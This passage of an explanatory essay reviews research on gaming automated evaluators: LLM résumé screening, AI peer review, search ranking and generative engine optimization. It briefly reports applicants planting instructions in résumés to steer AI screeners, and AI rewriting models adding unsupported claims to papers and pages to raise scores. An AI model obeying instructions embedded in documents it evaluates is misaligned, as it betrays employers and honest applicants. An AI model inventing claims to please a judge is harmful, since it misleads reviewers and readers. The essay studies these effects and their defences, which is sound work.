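The panel worked better, but the two small models can outvote the large one, and they may be poor judges. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports a different test in which one of them, LLaMA-3.2-3B, gave the better-qualified candidate the higher score in only 55% of pairs. A panel that chose almost at random would also show little self-preference, so an employer should also check whether the panel still finds the best candidates.

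### Inconsistent scores

Privacy International tested two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. On each platform, its staff posted ten identical listings for a technologist and applied to each with the same CV under a different test candidate. They did the same for a legal officer. Identical CVs got different scores on both platforms, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

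The staff also had ChatGPT write a CV from the wording of the job description. This CV scored higher than the human-written one, even though only the human-written one named the candidate's employers and universities. The test was small and covered two products, one of which describes its AI features as a beta version, but it suggests that the effect of AI writing also occurs outside the laboratory.

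Small changes to a résumé can also give an applicant another random chance at a higher score. Chen and Xiao changed the wording, structure or layout of invented candidates' résumés while keeping the qualifications the same. Across six small open models, these edits altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of the decisions about which of two candidates scored higher. An altered decision may be more accurate than the original, but an applicant benefits from a favorable change whether or not it is.

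This kind of noise favours people who apply often, as it favours people who retake an exam. But unlike a language certificate, a job can usually go to only one applicant, so the gain shrinks as others apply more often too.

### Who loses when everyone can write well

Job applications have become much more numerous. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in a single year, according to a 2025 news report cited by Cui, Dias and Ye. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) has the best figures for individual applicants. It covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024, and compares those sent before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

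| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications per worker | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| Success rate per application, relative to the first period | 1 | 0.45 |
| Share of workers never yet hired on the site | 71% | 84% |
| Share of applications from such workers | 12.5% | 20.7% |

The average worker sent 23% more applications but won about 45% fewer of these jobs. AI writing may not be the only reason, since the second period was three months shorter and had fewer jobs and more workers.

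Before ChatGPT, newcomers sent fewer than two applications each on average, and workers who had already been hired on the site sent 87.5% of all applications. These repeat players' advantage has little to do with learning what an evaluator rewards. The site's software ranks applications for employers mostly by the worker's reputation and past performance on the site, which a newcomer can't get from a coach or a writing tool, and it ignores the price and the written proposal.

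Galdin and Silbert mainly compare workers by ability rather than by number of applications, so their results don't show whether a worker's fiftieth proposal does better than the first. Pagan and Xu's experiments don't show this either, since they used CVs from public collections and had no repeat applicants. None of these studies compares clients of résumé services with similar people who didn't pay for help. In April 2023, the platform itself began offering some paying members an AI program that writes a proposal with one click, and workers used it for 14% of the applications in the later period.

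Before ChatGPT, employers highly valued proposals tailored to the details of the job. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. Tailoring took time, and the workers who spent that time were more likely to complete the job successfully. After ChatGPT, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would succeed.

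To estimate who loses from this, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. More capable workers tended to need higher pay, and without a convincing proposal they found it harder to compete with workers who charged less. Ratings and other visible characteristics didn't make up for the loss, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

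The 19% fall therefore comes from a simulation in which the signal is lost altogether. In practice, proposals may still carry some information, and employers can look for other evidence, such as a test or a conversation.

In an earlier field experiment, *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) randomly gave some of nearly half a million job seekers help with their writing, which raised their chance of getting hired by 8%. The two findings are compatible. An applicant with help may do better than one without it, and some of that gain may come at the other applicant's expense. If everyone has the same help, that advantage disappears, and employers may lose a way to tell applicants apart.

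Employers can also waste applicants' time with AI. In another experiment, described in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) offered a random group of employers an AI-written first draft of their job posts. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of hires didn't rise. According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, a post written with AI was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, partly because the tool attracted employers who weren't serious about hiring. Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss to job seekers was six times the value of the time employers saved. Much of this loss probably falls on people who apply often, since they answer more of these posts.

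### Exaggeration in AI interviews

Some companies also use AI to score recorded interviews, in which applicants answer standard questions on video without an interviewer. Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues studied hundreds of online job seekers in this situation. Melancon (2026) describes the results in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, an article for the university's news site. Applicants exaggerated considerably more when they knew that an AI would evaluate them. They said they had to because they couldn't predict which answers the system would score highly.

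The AI scored applicants who exaggerated as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally marked down the exaggerators. Melancon doesn't report that exaggerating raised anyone's score with the AI. It would help an applicant most if the AI credited them with a qualification they lacked.

In another experiment, the researchers told some applicants which qualities the AI would rate and what it would look for, including facial expressions, keywords and the sentiment of their words. These applicants behaved as authentically as those who expected a human evaluator. Uncertainty here had encouraged the gaming that employers often try to prevent by keeping their criteria secret. An explanation also gives first-time applicants some of the knowledge they would otherwise have to pay a coach for.

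But telling applicants about AI may deter some of them. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers, found that about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would match them with employers. The researchers disclosed the use of AI, which is different from explaining what it looks for, so an employer that does both might lose fewer applicants.

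Applicants can also try to direct an AI screener by putting instructions in their résumés. This is easier to prevent, at least in tests. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that clearly separating résumé text from the employer's instructions cut compliance with applicants' instructions from about 96% to below 6%.

### The two-ticket scheme

If some applicants have better writing tools than others, an employer can offer everyone the same help. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, propose that the employer rewrite each résumé with its own language model, score both versions, and keep the higher score. The applicant still submits only one résumé.

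The idea came from tests with several models and an open-source program that scores résumés against a job description. Newer, more expensive models tended to raise scores more than cheaper ones, and having the same model rewrite a résumé a second time added little. These results support the view that which tool applicants use matters more than how many times they use it, though rewriting a résumé twice is different from applying twice and learning from the result.

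To see why the scheme helps, take a candidate whose original résumé would fall short. Let *a* be the chance that the candidate's own AI rewrite also falls short, and *h* the chance that the employer's rewrite does. The candidate fails only if both do, so

chance of passing = 1 − *a* × *h*.

Suppose *a* is 0.4 for an applicant with a good tool and 0.7 for one with a weaker tool. Under ordinary screening, they pass 60% and 30% of the time. If *h* is 0.5, the scheme raises these pass rates to 80% and 65%, so the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 15. In general, the scheme multiplies the gap by *h*, which can't be more than 1.

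Cohen and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the scheme never widens the gap, and that it accepts at least as many qualified candidates from both groups. The assumptions are demanding:

- Both groups have equally good résumés before anyone uses AI.
- A rewrite changes only the style of a résumé, never the facts, and the original style has no influence on the result.
- Rewriting is free, and applicants know which of their two versions will score higher.
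- The employer sets the pass mark to exclude every unqualified candidate, and the best pass mark is the same with and without the scheme.

The third assumption is odd in a market where applicants get so little feedback, although they could practise on a copy of the scoring program if one is available. The last assumption could easily fail. It holds if the employer's model is no better than the best one that applicants use, but the proof doesn't cover an employer with only ten interview slots, who would have to raise the pass mark when more people clear it.

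Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the employer repeats the process many times, the applicant's own tool eventually stops mattering. This requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the best one applicants use.

The researchers tested the two-ticket version on 520 real résumés from project managers and designers. A random half of the candidates could use GPT-4o, the same model the employer used, while the others had a weaker tool or none. The researchers counted a candidate as qualified if the résumé came from the right occupation.

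| Job and weaker group's tool | Qualified candidates accepted, ordinary → two-ticket | Gap between groups, ordinary → two-ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager, no AI | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 points |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 points |
| Project manager, GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 points |
| Designer, no AI | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 points |
| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 points |
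| Designer, GPT-4o-mini | 33% → 36% | 0 → 1 points |

The scheme helped most when the weaker group had no AI. When that group had GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offered free at the time, there was little gap to close. A good free tool may therefore achieve much of what the scheme does, at least until paid models are clearly better again. Even with two tickets, the software still rejected most of the qualified candidates.

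The scoring program in this test compared words, so the results don't show how the scheme would work with an LLM judge. The scheme might reduce the advantage from self-preference, because every candidate's résumé would have a version written by the employer's model. It would do less to offset the advantage of applicants who have learned which facts to include, since the employer's model can only rewrite what is already in the résumé.

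## Authors and AI peer reviewers

Scientists can make a good guess about which AI might review their papers, whereas job applicants seldom know which software will screen their résumés. The AI reviewer probably runs on a well-known public model, and the large conferences publish their reviewer guidelines. Before submitting, an author can give a draft and the guidelines to a similar model, ask for a review with a score, revise, and repeat.

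Most research on this comes from machine learning, where scientists publish mainly at large annual conferences. Several reviewers, often authors of other submissions, score and comment on each paper, and senior researchers called area chairs weigh the reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest of these conferences, had 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 and 18,054 reviewers, who wrote about four reviews each (ICLR, 2026).

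### Where AI already reviews papers

AAAI, another large AI conference, gave its 2026 submissions an AI review alongside the human ones. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the AI reviews contain no scores or recommendations, and people make every decision. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors.

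Other conferences are trying different arrangements. AISTATS 2027 scheduled authors to receive an AI review alongside the human reviews in November 2026. EMNLP 2026 showed authors an AI review only after they had answered the human reviewers, and did not use it in the decision. In NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, volunteers reviewed papers with no AI, with open-ended help from an LLM, or with more structured help, and area chairs rated the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if any, the reviewers had used. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that medical journal publishers have tried combining human and AI review to speed up decisions.

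Unofficial use is harder to measure. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with LLMs it hasn't approved, and AAAI lets reviewers use tools to improve a review's wording but not to generate its content. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes 795 reviews written with LLMs by 506 people who had agreed not to use them. The conference rejected 497 papers because the reviewers their authors had nominated were among those 506.

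In 2026, ICLR let reviewers use AI help if they disclosed it. Baumann and colleagues examined 75,800 reviews, of which a commercial detector classed 15,899 (21%) as AI-generated. If these were spread at random, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance of getting at least one of them. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires reviewers who use an LLM to submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model.

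### Practising before the deadline

AAAI did not let authors try its AI reviewer before they submitted, but authors can build an imitation. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* by giving three commercial models a paper's PDF and ICLR's official guidelines. When a model reviewed the same paper three times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 on a ten-point scale, depending on the model. Even at 0.28, an author would need three reviews of each version to detect a half-point difference. By the same calculation, the consulting firm in the grant example needed 32 applications of each kind.

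Some models score the same paper less consistently. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had four open models review each paper three times. The three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and for 22.1% the spread was more than half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Average results also changed considerably with the wording of the reviewing instructions, which authors usually don't know.

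Authors can practise cheaply against an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues paid about $0.25 to have a model rewrite a whole paper, and Li, Zhang and colleagues spent about $1 and five minutes repeatedly rewriting an abstract. Conference organisers can't see or count these attempts. A first-time author can therefore collect more AI reviews in a weekend than a laboratory would get from years of real submissions. An author becomes a repeat player here by rehearsing a lot, and a long record of submissions adds little.

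### What one rewrite gains

Experiments have tested how AI reviewers respond to visible edits to a paper's text, as opposed to hidden instructions, which most conferences forbid. Baumann and colleagues took 60 random ICLR 2026 papers and had an AI reviewer assess each one. They then gave the paper and its review to a language model, which rewrote the paper once without human help or new experiments. They tested every combination of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, for a total of 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition.

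The researchers call this *paper laundering* and attribute the gain mainly to style. The rewritten papers had more hedging words, such as "may", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". But the rewriting model sometimes added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Hatzel and colleagues object that the prompts did not limit the model to cosmetic changes and may have encouraged larger ones. The 0.45 points therefore include some reward for new and possibly false claims.

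Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, found a smaller gain. They revised human-written papers that three reviewing models had all scored below 6, and one revision raised the average score by 0.26 to 0.30 points, depending on the model. Even this may be too high, because the researchers had picked the papers for their low scores, and some of those scores would have risen in a second review without any changes.

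### What many rounds gain

Yang and colleagues built a system that revises a paper for up to eight rounds:

1. The AI reviewer writes three independent reviews of the current best version.
2. The same model, now working on the author's side, picks out the complaints that recur and chooses responses from a list of more than 20 writing strategies, avoiding any that backfired earlier.
3. It edits the paper, and the AI reviewer writes three reviews of the new version.
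4. The system keeps the new version only if it scores better overall, the reviews find more strengths in it, and their criticism hasn't become much harsher.

Across more than 500 unpublished papers and three reviewing models, scores rose by 1.21 points on average, and 75% of papers gained at least a full point. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, the average went from 3.80 to 5.27. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. Scores for papers with an obvious experimental gap, such as tests on a single dataset, tended to stop rising at 5.0 to 5.5, below the usual threshold for acceptance.

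On a subset of the papers, the researchers compared their system with simpler methods, including a reproduction of Baumann and colleagues' single rewrite.

| Method | Rounds | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract | 8 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated edits from a fixed list of strategies | 8 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
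| Repeated edits chosen in response to the reviews | 8 | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The full system gained more than four times as much as a single rewrite. Luck explains little of this, because picking the best of eight equally good versions, each with three reviews, would add about 0.23 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The third row is close to what a coach could offer, a list of edits that have often worked before. It accounted for more than half of the full gain, and the rest came from responding to each paper's own reviews.

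Repetition also helped when Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper. In each of five rounds, their program usually tried four new abstracts and had a model review the paper six times with each. The researchers tested 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI, and compared eight reviews of each original paper with eight of its final version. Counting the best of three rewriting strategies, about 38% of papers had a statistically significant increase in score. Those papers gained 1.31 points on average with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

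These averages leave out the papers whose scores didn't clearly rise, so they aren't comparable with the gains in the table. Chance may have contributed to the 38%. With three strategies and a 5% risk of a false positive for each, up to 14% of papers could pass the test even if no abstract made a difference. The effect was weaker on 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*, where the strongest strategy succeeded on four papers with Gemini and one with GPT. Those papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read.

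Spending more may raise a paper's score further. Li, Zhang and colleagues took one paper that their program had failed to improve significantly and spent about 17 times as much on it. Its score rose by about a point more than before, but this is a single example. At these prices, the larger budget would still be less than $20.

### Ten rounds with little effect

Hatzel and colleagues got much weaker results from a larger sample of 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language technology. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited each paper ten times. As a control, the researchers also had it review the unedited papers repeatedly to measure how often scores change without edits.

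| Permitted edits | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| No explicit limit | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Anything, including invented results | 28% | 36% | 36% |

After cosmetic editing, 36% of the papers rose, compared with 27% of the unedited controls, so the editing added only about nine percentage points. The share of papers that fell was also about six percentage points lower with editing. Permitting the model to invent results did not help more, perhaps because it seldom did so and mostly added detail about methods instead.

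Hatzel and colleagues' system kept each edit whether or not the score had risen, which is one likely reason their results differ from Yang and colleagues'. It also relied on one review per round, from a model whose scores varied. An author who revises ten times without checking which changes helped may end up with a paper about as good as the original. Much of the benefit of repeated revision seems to come from comparing versions and discarding the worse ones, a form of best-of-N selection.

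### Better papers or bolder claims

Yang and colleagues let their system rephrase the description of the methods and rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, but they did not let it change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. The most successful edits changed how a paper presented its importance. The system kept the new version in 49% of rounds that rewrote the comparison with earlier research and 45% of those that expanded the discussion, compared with 28% of those that polished the prose.

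One paper's score rose from 3 to 6 after a revision that kept the same two datasets and the same numbers. The AI reviewer had first criticized the paper for using only two datasets. The revision described them as "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer repeated the phrase as praise, though a milder version of the criticism remained. The revision also disclosed some minor limitations. The next review listed two new weaknesses, both of which matched those limitations.

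It is less clear whether the science stayed the same. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. They rated the experimental setup as almost unchanged (1.93 out of 2) but gave the main claims only 0.97, where 1 means partially different. Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the researchers' own threshold for preserved content. The system seems to have kept the evidence fixed while changing the claims based on it. A human reviewer might object to that, though some edits, such as a clearer comparison with earlier research, could make a paper more useful.

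Li, Gu and colleagues compared AI reviews of 22 pairs of original and revised papers, and collected the 230 issues that the reviewer raised only about the original. Fifty-six of them required something that rewriting can't supply, such as a new baseline. The revision had dealt with 81 of the other 174, or 47%. The researchers present this as evidence of real improvement, and for those 81 issues it is. The remaining 149 issues, or 65% of the total, disappeared without a remedy. Some of these would have disappeared even without a revision, because two AI reviews of the same text don't always raise the same points.

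Feedback can do more when the author can run experiments. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that revised rejected papers over several rounds, doing new work as well as rewriting. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. An AI reviewer that had not guided the revisions also gave the later versions higher scores. Revisions based on reviews improved the papers more than revisions based on the same general instructions each time, so the content of the feedback mattered.

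ICML offered its authors this kind of help in January 2026, through a Google tool that commented on about 4,500 papers before the deadline. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 31% of survey respondents with experimental papers ran new experiments because of the feedback. Among those with theoretical papers, 35% said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. These figures may be flattering, because only 869 people answered and the report was written by people from Google and the conference. Still, the respondents described substantial work that rewording could not replace. ICML did not show the comments to its reviewers, and nearly any author could use the tool, including newcomers with no experienced colleagues to ask.

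### Reviewers the author did not practise on

An author may get practice reviews from one model and the actual review from another. Yang and colleagues tested this situation by having each of their three models review papers that the system had revised for a different model.

| Model used for practice | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
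| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The average gain was 1.42 points when the final reviewer was the practice model and 0.88 when it wasn't, so about 60% carried over. This varied widely between models. Practice with GPT-5-mini produced almost no gain when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the final reviewer, while practice with one Claude model worked well on the other. The practice model also did the editing, so part of the larger gain when it was the final reviewer may be self-preference. All three models date from 2025, and the figures could differ for the stronger models of late 2026.

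Changing the guidelines made little difference. Papers that the system had revised under ICLR's guidelines gained 0.60 points under NeurIPS's guidelines and 0.53 under ICML's, on six-point scales. Those gains are 11–12% of the scale's range, compared with 13% under ICLR's own guidelines. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that their abstracts also worked with other models and instructions. The abstracts succeeded less often, but the gain was about as large when they did. Keeping its choice of model secret would therefore give a conference limited protection.

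Nobody has shown that these gains get papers accepted. Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI scores for 8,015 ICLR papers. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a better human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and a better AI score 71% of the time. An extra point from an AI reviewer probably helps an author less than one from a person, at least while people make the decisions.

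### Papers that revision does not help

Li, Gu and colleagues ran their revisions on 100 human-written ICLR papers for up to six rounds. Many of the papers that still scored low at the end were bias audits, studies of how models fail, or other work on the limitations and risks of AI. These papers' average score went from 5.00 to 4.75 over five revisions with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, and from 5.70 to 5.75 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human reviewers had given them average scores of 4.5 to 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several.

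The researchers chose this group because its scores had stayed low, so the flat averages are unsurprising. A better test matched each paper about limitations with one that proposed a new method and had the same human score. The AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. If AI reviews gained more influence, some authors could raise their scores more by changing their subject than by revising their papers. Experienced authors would probably notice this sooner than newcomers.

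### Submission limits and fees

Conferences have started to limit how many papers each person can submit. The limits are mainly meant to save reviewers' time, but they also affect repeat participants.

| Organisation | Rule |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | At most 20 papers per author, and only one if none of its authors qualifies as a reviewer |
| AAAI-27 | At most 10 papers per author in the main technical track |
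| IJCAI-ECAI 2026 | $100 per paper, waived if none of its authors is on another submission |
| US National Institutes of Health | At most six grant applications per principal investigator in a calendar year, since September 2025 |

The limit of 20 will affect few people. In its post on the 2027 rules, ICLR says that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. Many had acceptance rates well below the conference average. Submitting many papers evidently didn't teach these authors how to succeed, though they may also have had less time for each paper. AAAI's limit is half as high and probably affects more research groups.

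ICLR's other limit affects many more people. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer, and about 40% of those came from authors with several such papers. ICLR rejected a quarter of the group without review, and it accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee. The organisers say many papers in the group were excellent.

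IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) is better for newcomers, since people who submit one paper usually pay nothing. A group with 20 papers pays $2,000 to support reviewers. The fee may not discourage many weak submissions, because a paper with a 5% chance of acceptance is still worth submitting for $100 to anyone who values acceptance at more than $2,000. A paper at a leading conference can be worth far more than that to a career.

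No measurements of these rules' effects seem to be available yet. ICLR plans to share data, and IJCAI-ECAI has promised to assess its fee. The rules can limit the advantage of submitting many papers in the hope that some get generous reviewers. They don't limit rehearsal and may encourage it, because an author with fewer submissions has more reason to perfect each one. A limit at one conference also doesn't stop an author from submitting a rejected paper to another. In a NeurIPS experiment that Hatzel and colleagues cite, a paper rejected by one committee had roughly a 15% chance of acceptance by another. If that chance stayed the same each time, 39% of rejected papers would be accepted somewhere within three more attempts. The true figure should be lower, because papers that keep failing tend to be weaker.

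ICLR's rule for newcomers could also create a new kind of intermediary. A newcomer with two papers can submit both by adding a co-author who qualifies as a reviewer. The organisers acknowledge that this gives established researchers a reason to offer their names for work they didn't do, and have asked people to report such offers.

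## Websites, search engines and AI answer engines

Most of the evaluators described so far stay the same long enough for people to study them, but Google often changes its ranking software, partly to undo the gains of people who have learned how to raise their sites' rankings. Web search is therefore a good test of whether updating an evaluator removes the repeat player's advantage.

*Search engine optimization* (SEO) means changing a website to make it appear higher in search results. Some changes, such as clearer headings, may also help readers, but repeating a popular search term throughout a page helps only the ranking. Site owners have done both for more than two decades, which probably makes this the longest-running contest between people and an automated evaluator. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages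 use SEO in some form.

A site owner publishes a page once, but the search engine ranks it again for every search. An owner with a thousand pages can change a hundred of them and see whether they rank higher, while an owner with one page learns much less and may hire an agency that manages many sites.

### Eleven updates in about a year

Bevendorff and colleagues tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews, from "best headphones" to "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial updates in that time, about one every five weeks.

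Many review pages contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web had such links, but most of those in the search results did. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and text that was longer, more repetitive and easier to read. These are averages over millions of results, so they don't explain why a particular page ranked where it did. Spam pages were also hard to identify. When two of the researchers independently sorted the most frequent sites into types such as magazines, content farms and spam, they agreed only about three quarters of the time.

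Google's updates improved the results only temporarily, and the researchers concluded that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game that is SEO spam". Some of their other findings were less bleak. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* points out that Google's results improved somewhat between the start and end of the study, and Fortune (2024) notes that Google had more effective countermeasures than its competitors. Google objected, in a statement to Fast Company Middle East, that the study looked only "narrowly at product review content". The objection is fair, because commissions make SEO unusually rewarding for product reviews, and other searches may attract less of it.

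Frequent updates may also hurt small sites more than large ones, just as replacing the foundation's model every year hurt small applicants more in the grant example. If a trick costs $500 to discover and earns $1 per page per day until the next update, an owner needs 15 pages to recover the cost when updates come every five weeks, but only two when they come once a year.

### When gaming improves the ranking

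Suppressing SEO is not always good for searchers, at least in theory. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, built an economic model of "black hat" SEO, which raises a page's rank without making the page more relevant. Two sites compete for the top result. The search engine can't observe their quality directly, so it ranks them by a score:

score = quality + *α* × effort + error,

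where *α* measures how strongly SEO affects the score. Each site compares the value of a visitor, *v*, with the cost of its effort, which is effort²/2. A little more effort raises either site's chance of winning by the same amount, so the sites' efforts are proportional to what a visitor is worth to them:

effort of site 1 / effort of site 2 = *v*₁ / *v*₂.

If two competing sites earn the same amount per visitor, their efforts cancel out and the ranking stays as it was, although both have paid for SEO. If one site earns three times as much per visitor, it makes three times the effort and outranks the other more often. This helps searchers when the site that earns more is also the better one, because its extra effort corrects some of the search engine's errors, but it hurts them when the site earns more by misleading its visitors.

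If SEO has only a small effect on scores, the site that values visitors less always ends up worse off. When the better site also values visitors more, it gains only if a visitor is worth more than twice as much to it as to its rival. Otherwise, it spends more on SEO than the extra visitors bring in. Searchers can therefore benefit from SEO even when both sites lose money on it.

Paid links change the result, because a good site that misses the top place can buy an advertisement, and a searcher disappointed by the top result can then click it. This makes the top place worth less to a poor site, which invests less in SEO. In this version of the model, SEO favours the better site even when poor sites earn more per visitor, provided that searchers don't mind clicking again. But the search engine earns less, because sites spend money on SEO that they might have spent on advertisements. A search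 engine company may therefore have a commercial reason to fight SEO, in addition to protecting searchers.

Berman and Katona also conclude that a search engine should fight SEO hard only if it is already good at judging quality. An update that blocks a trick without improving how the engine measures quality could make the results worse.

The sites in the model all know how to optimise, so the model is of little use for studying experience. But it can explain why a site with valuable visitors would pay for someone else's experience. Berman and Katona mention JCPenney, a large American retailer that had hired an SEO contractor. In the 2010 holiday season it suddenly rose to the top of Google's results for words such as "dresses", "bedding" and "furniture", and it benefited for a few months. JCPenney later fired the contractor over black hat techniques, and Google penalised the retailer.

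### Rewriting pages for AI answers

An AI answer engine, such as Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, finds several web pages and has a language model write one answer that cites them. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means rewriting a page so that the answer cites it earlier or uses more of it. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023). They built a simple engine that gave the top five Google results to GPT-3.5.

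One study measured a page's *visibility* as its share of the words in the answer, with less weight for later sentences. In a long answer, a word in the last sentence counts about 37% as much as one in the first. With five pages per answer, average visibility is about 20%. When a language model added quotations to one of the five pages, that page's visibility rose from 19.3% to 27.2%, a 41% increase. Repeating search terms instead, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

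Some of these changes could be improvements, since readers also value evidence. In one example, the model inserted "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%, but the rewrite improved the page only if the 70% figure was true.

The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) rejects the headline figure of about 40% as a general rule because it was the best result on one measure in one set-up. The survey also gives a low confidence rating to the claim that any honest form of GEO lastingly makes a site easier to find across several engines.

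### Learning what an engine rewards

Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, automated the search for better rewriting rules. Their system, AutoGEO, works as follows:

1. An engine answers thousands of questions, using five pages for each, and the system measures how visible each page is in the answer.
2. For each question, a language model compares the most visible page with the least visible one and explains the difference.
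3. The model reduces the explanations to short points and merges these, in stages, into general rules.
4. It discards vague or unreliable rules. A language model then rewrites pages to follow the rest.

One rule was to cover every key aspect of a topic. Another, for shopping questions, was to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations. With Gemini as the engine, rewriting pages by these rules raised their visibility from 20.2% to 43.8% on research questions and from 18.3% to 34.1% on shopping questions. The least visible pages rose from 9.5% to 35.8%, while the best older method raised them to only 16.8%. The engines' answers were mostly about as good as before, so readers were generally no worse off.

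Discovering the rules takes thousands of answers, which an agency can afford more easily than the owner of one site. But Wu and colleagues published their rules, so a newcomer who reads the paper can skip most of the learning. Using the rules is also much cheaper than discovering them, and the team trained a small model that rewrites pages for less than 1% of what the large one costs.

Most of the rules should still work after an update if it changes an engine no more than switching to another company's model would. Gemini and GPT shared 79% of their rules, and Claude shared 84% with each. Gemini's rules also raised visibility on the other two engines, though by less than those engines' own rules did. The rules differed much more by subject, with an overlap of 35–40% between shopping and the two general sets of questions.

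Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *AgenticGEO* about methods fitted closely to one engine. They say these methods get worse when the engine is updated. Both views can be right if updates mainly remove gains that depend on an engine's quirks. That would be good for the engine's owner, because advice such as covering a topic thoroughly would still work, and it also helps readers. But Wu and colleagues suggest that site owners keep monitoring the engines and update their rules automatically, and large sites can afford to do this more often.

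### One sentence and a newer chatbot

Online shops also have answer engines, where a product's rank in the list matters more than its share of the answer's words. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) matched each of 13,746 shopping requests from an internet forum with ten Amazon listings. A language model ranked the ten listings, another model rewrote one of them, and the first model ranked them again. The researchers tested five ranking models on 2,000 requests.

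Fifteen hand-written instructions, such as to sound authoritative or add a list of common questions, mostly failed. Only four did as well as simply asking for a description that would rank higher, and writing in the style of an advertisement moved products down by about two places. The researchers then had a model revise each instruction repeatedly, using results from four ranking models. This took about 8,000 rankings per instruction, not counting validation. The revisions improved results in 63 of the 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model.

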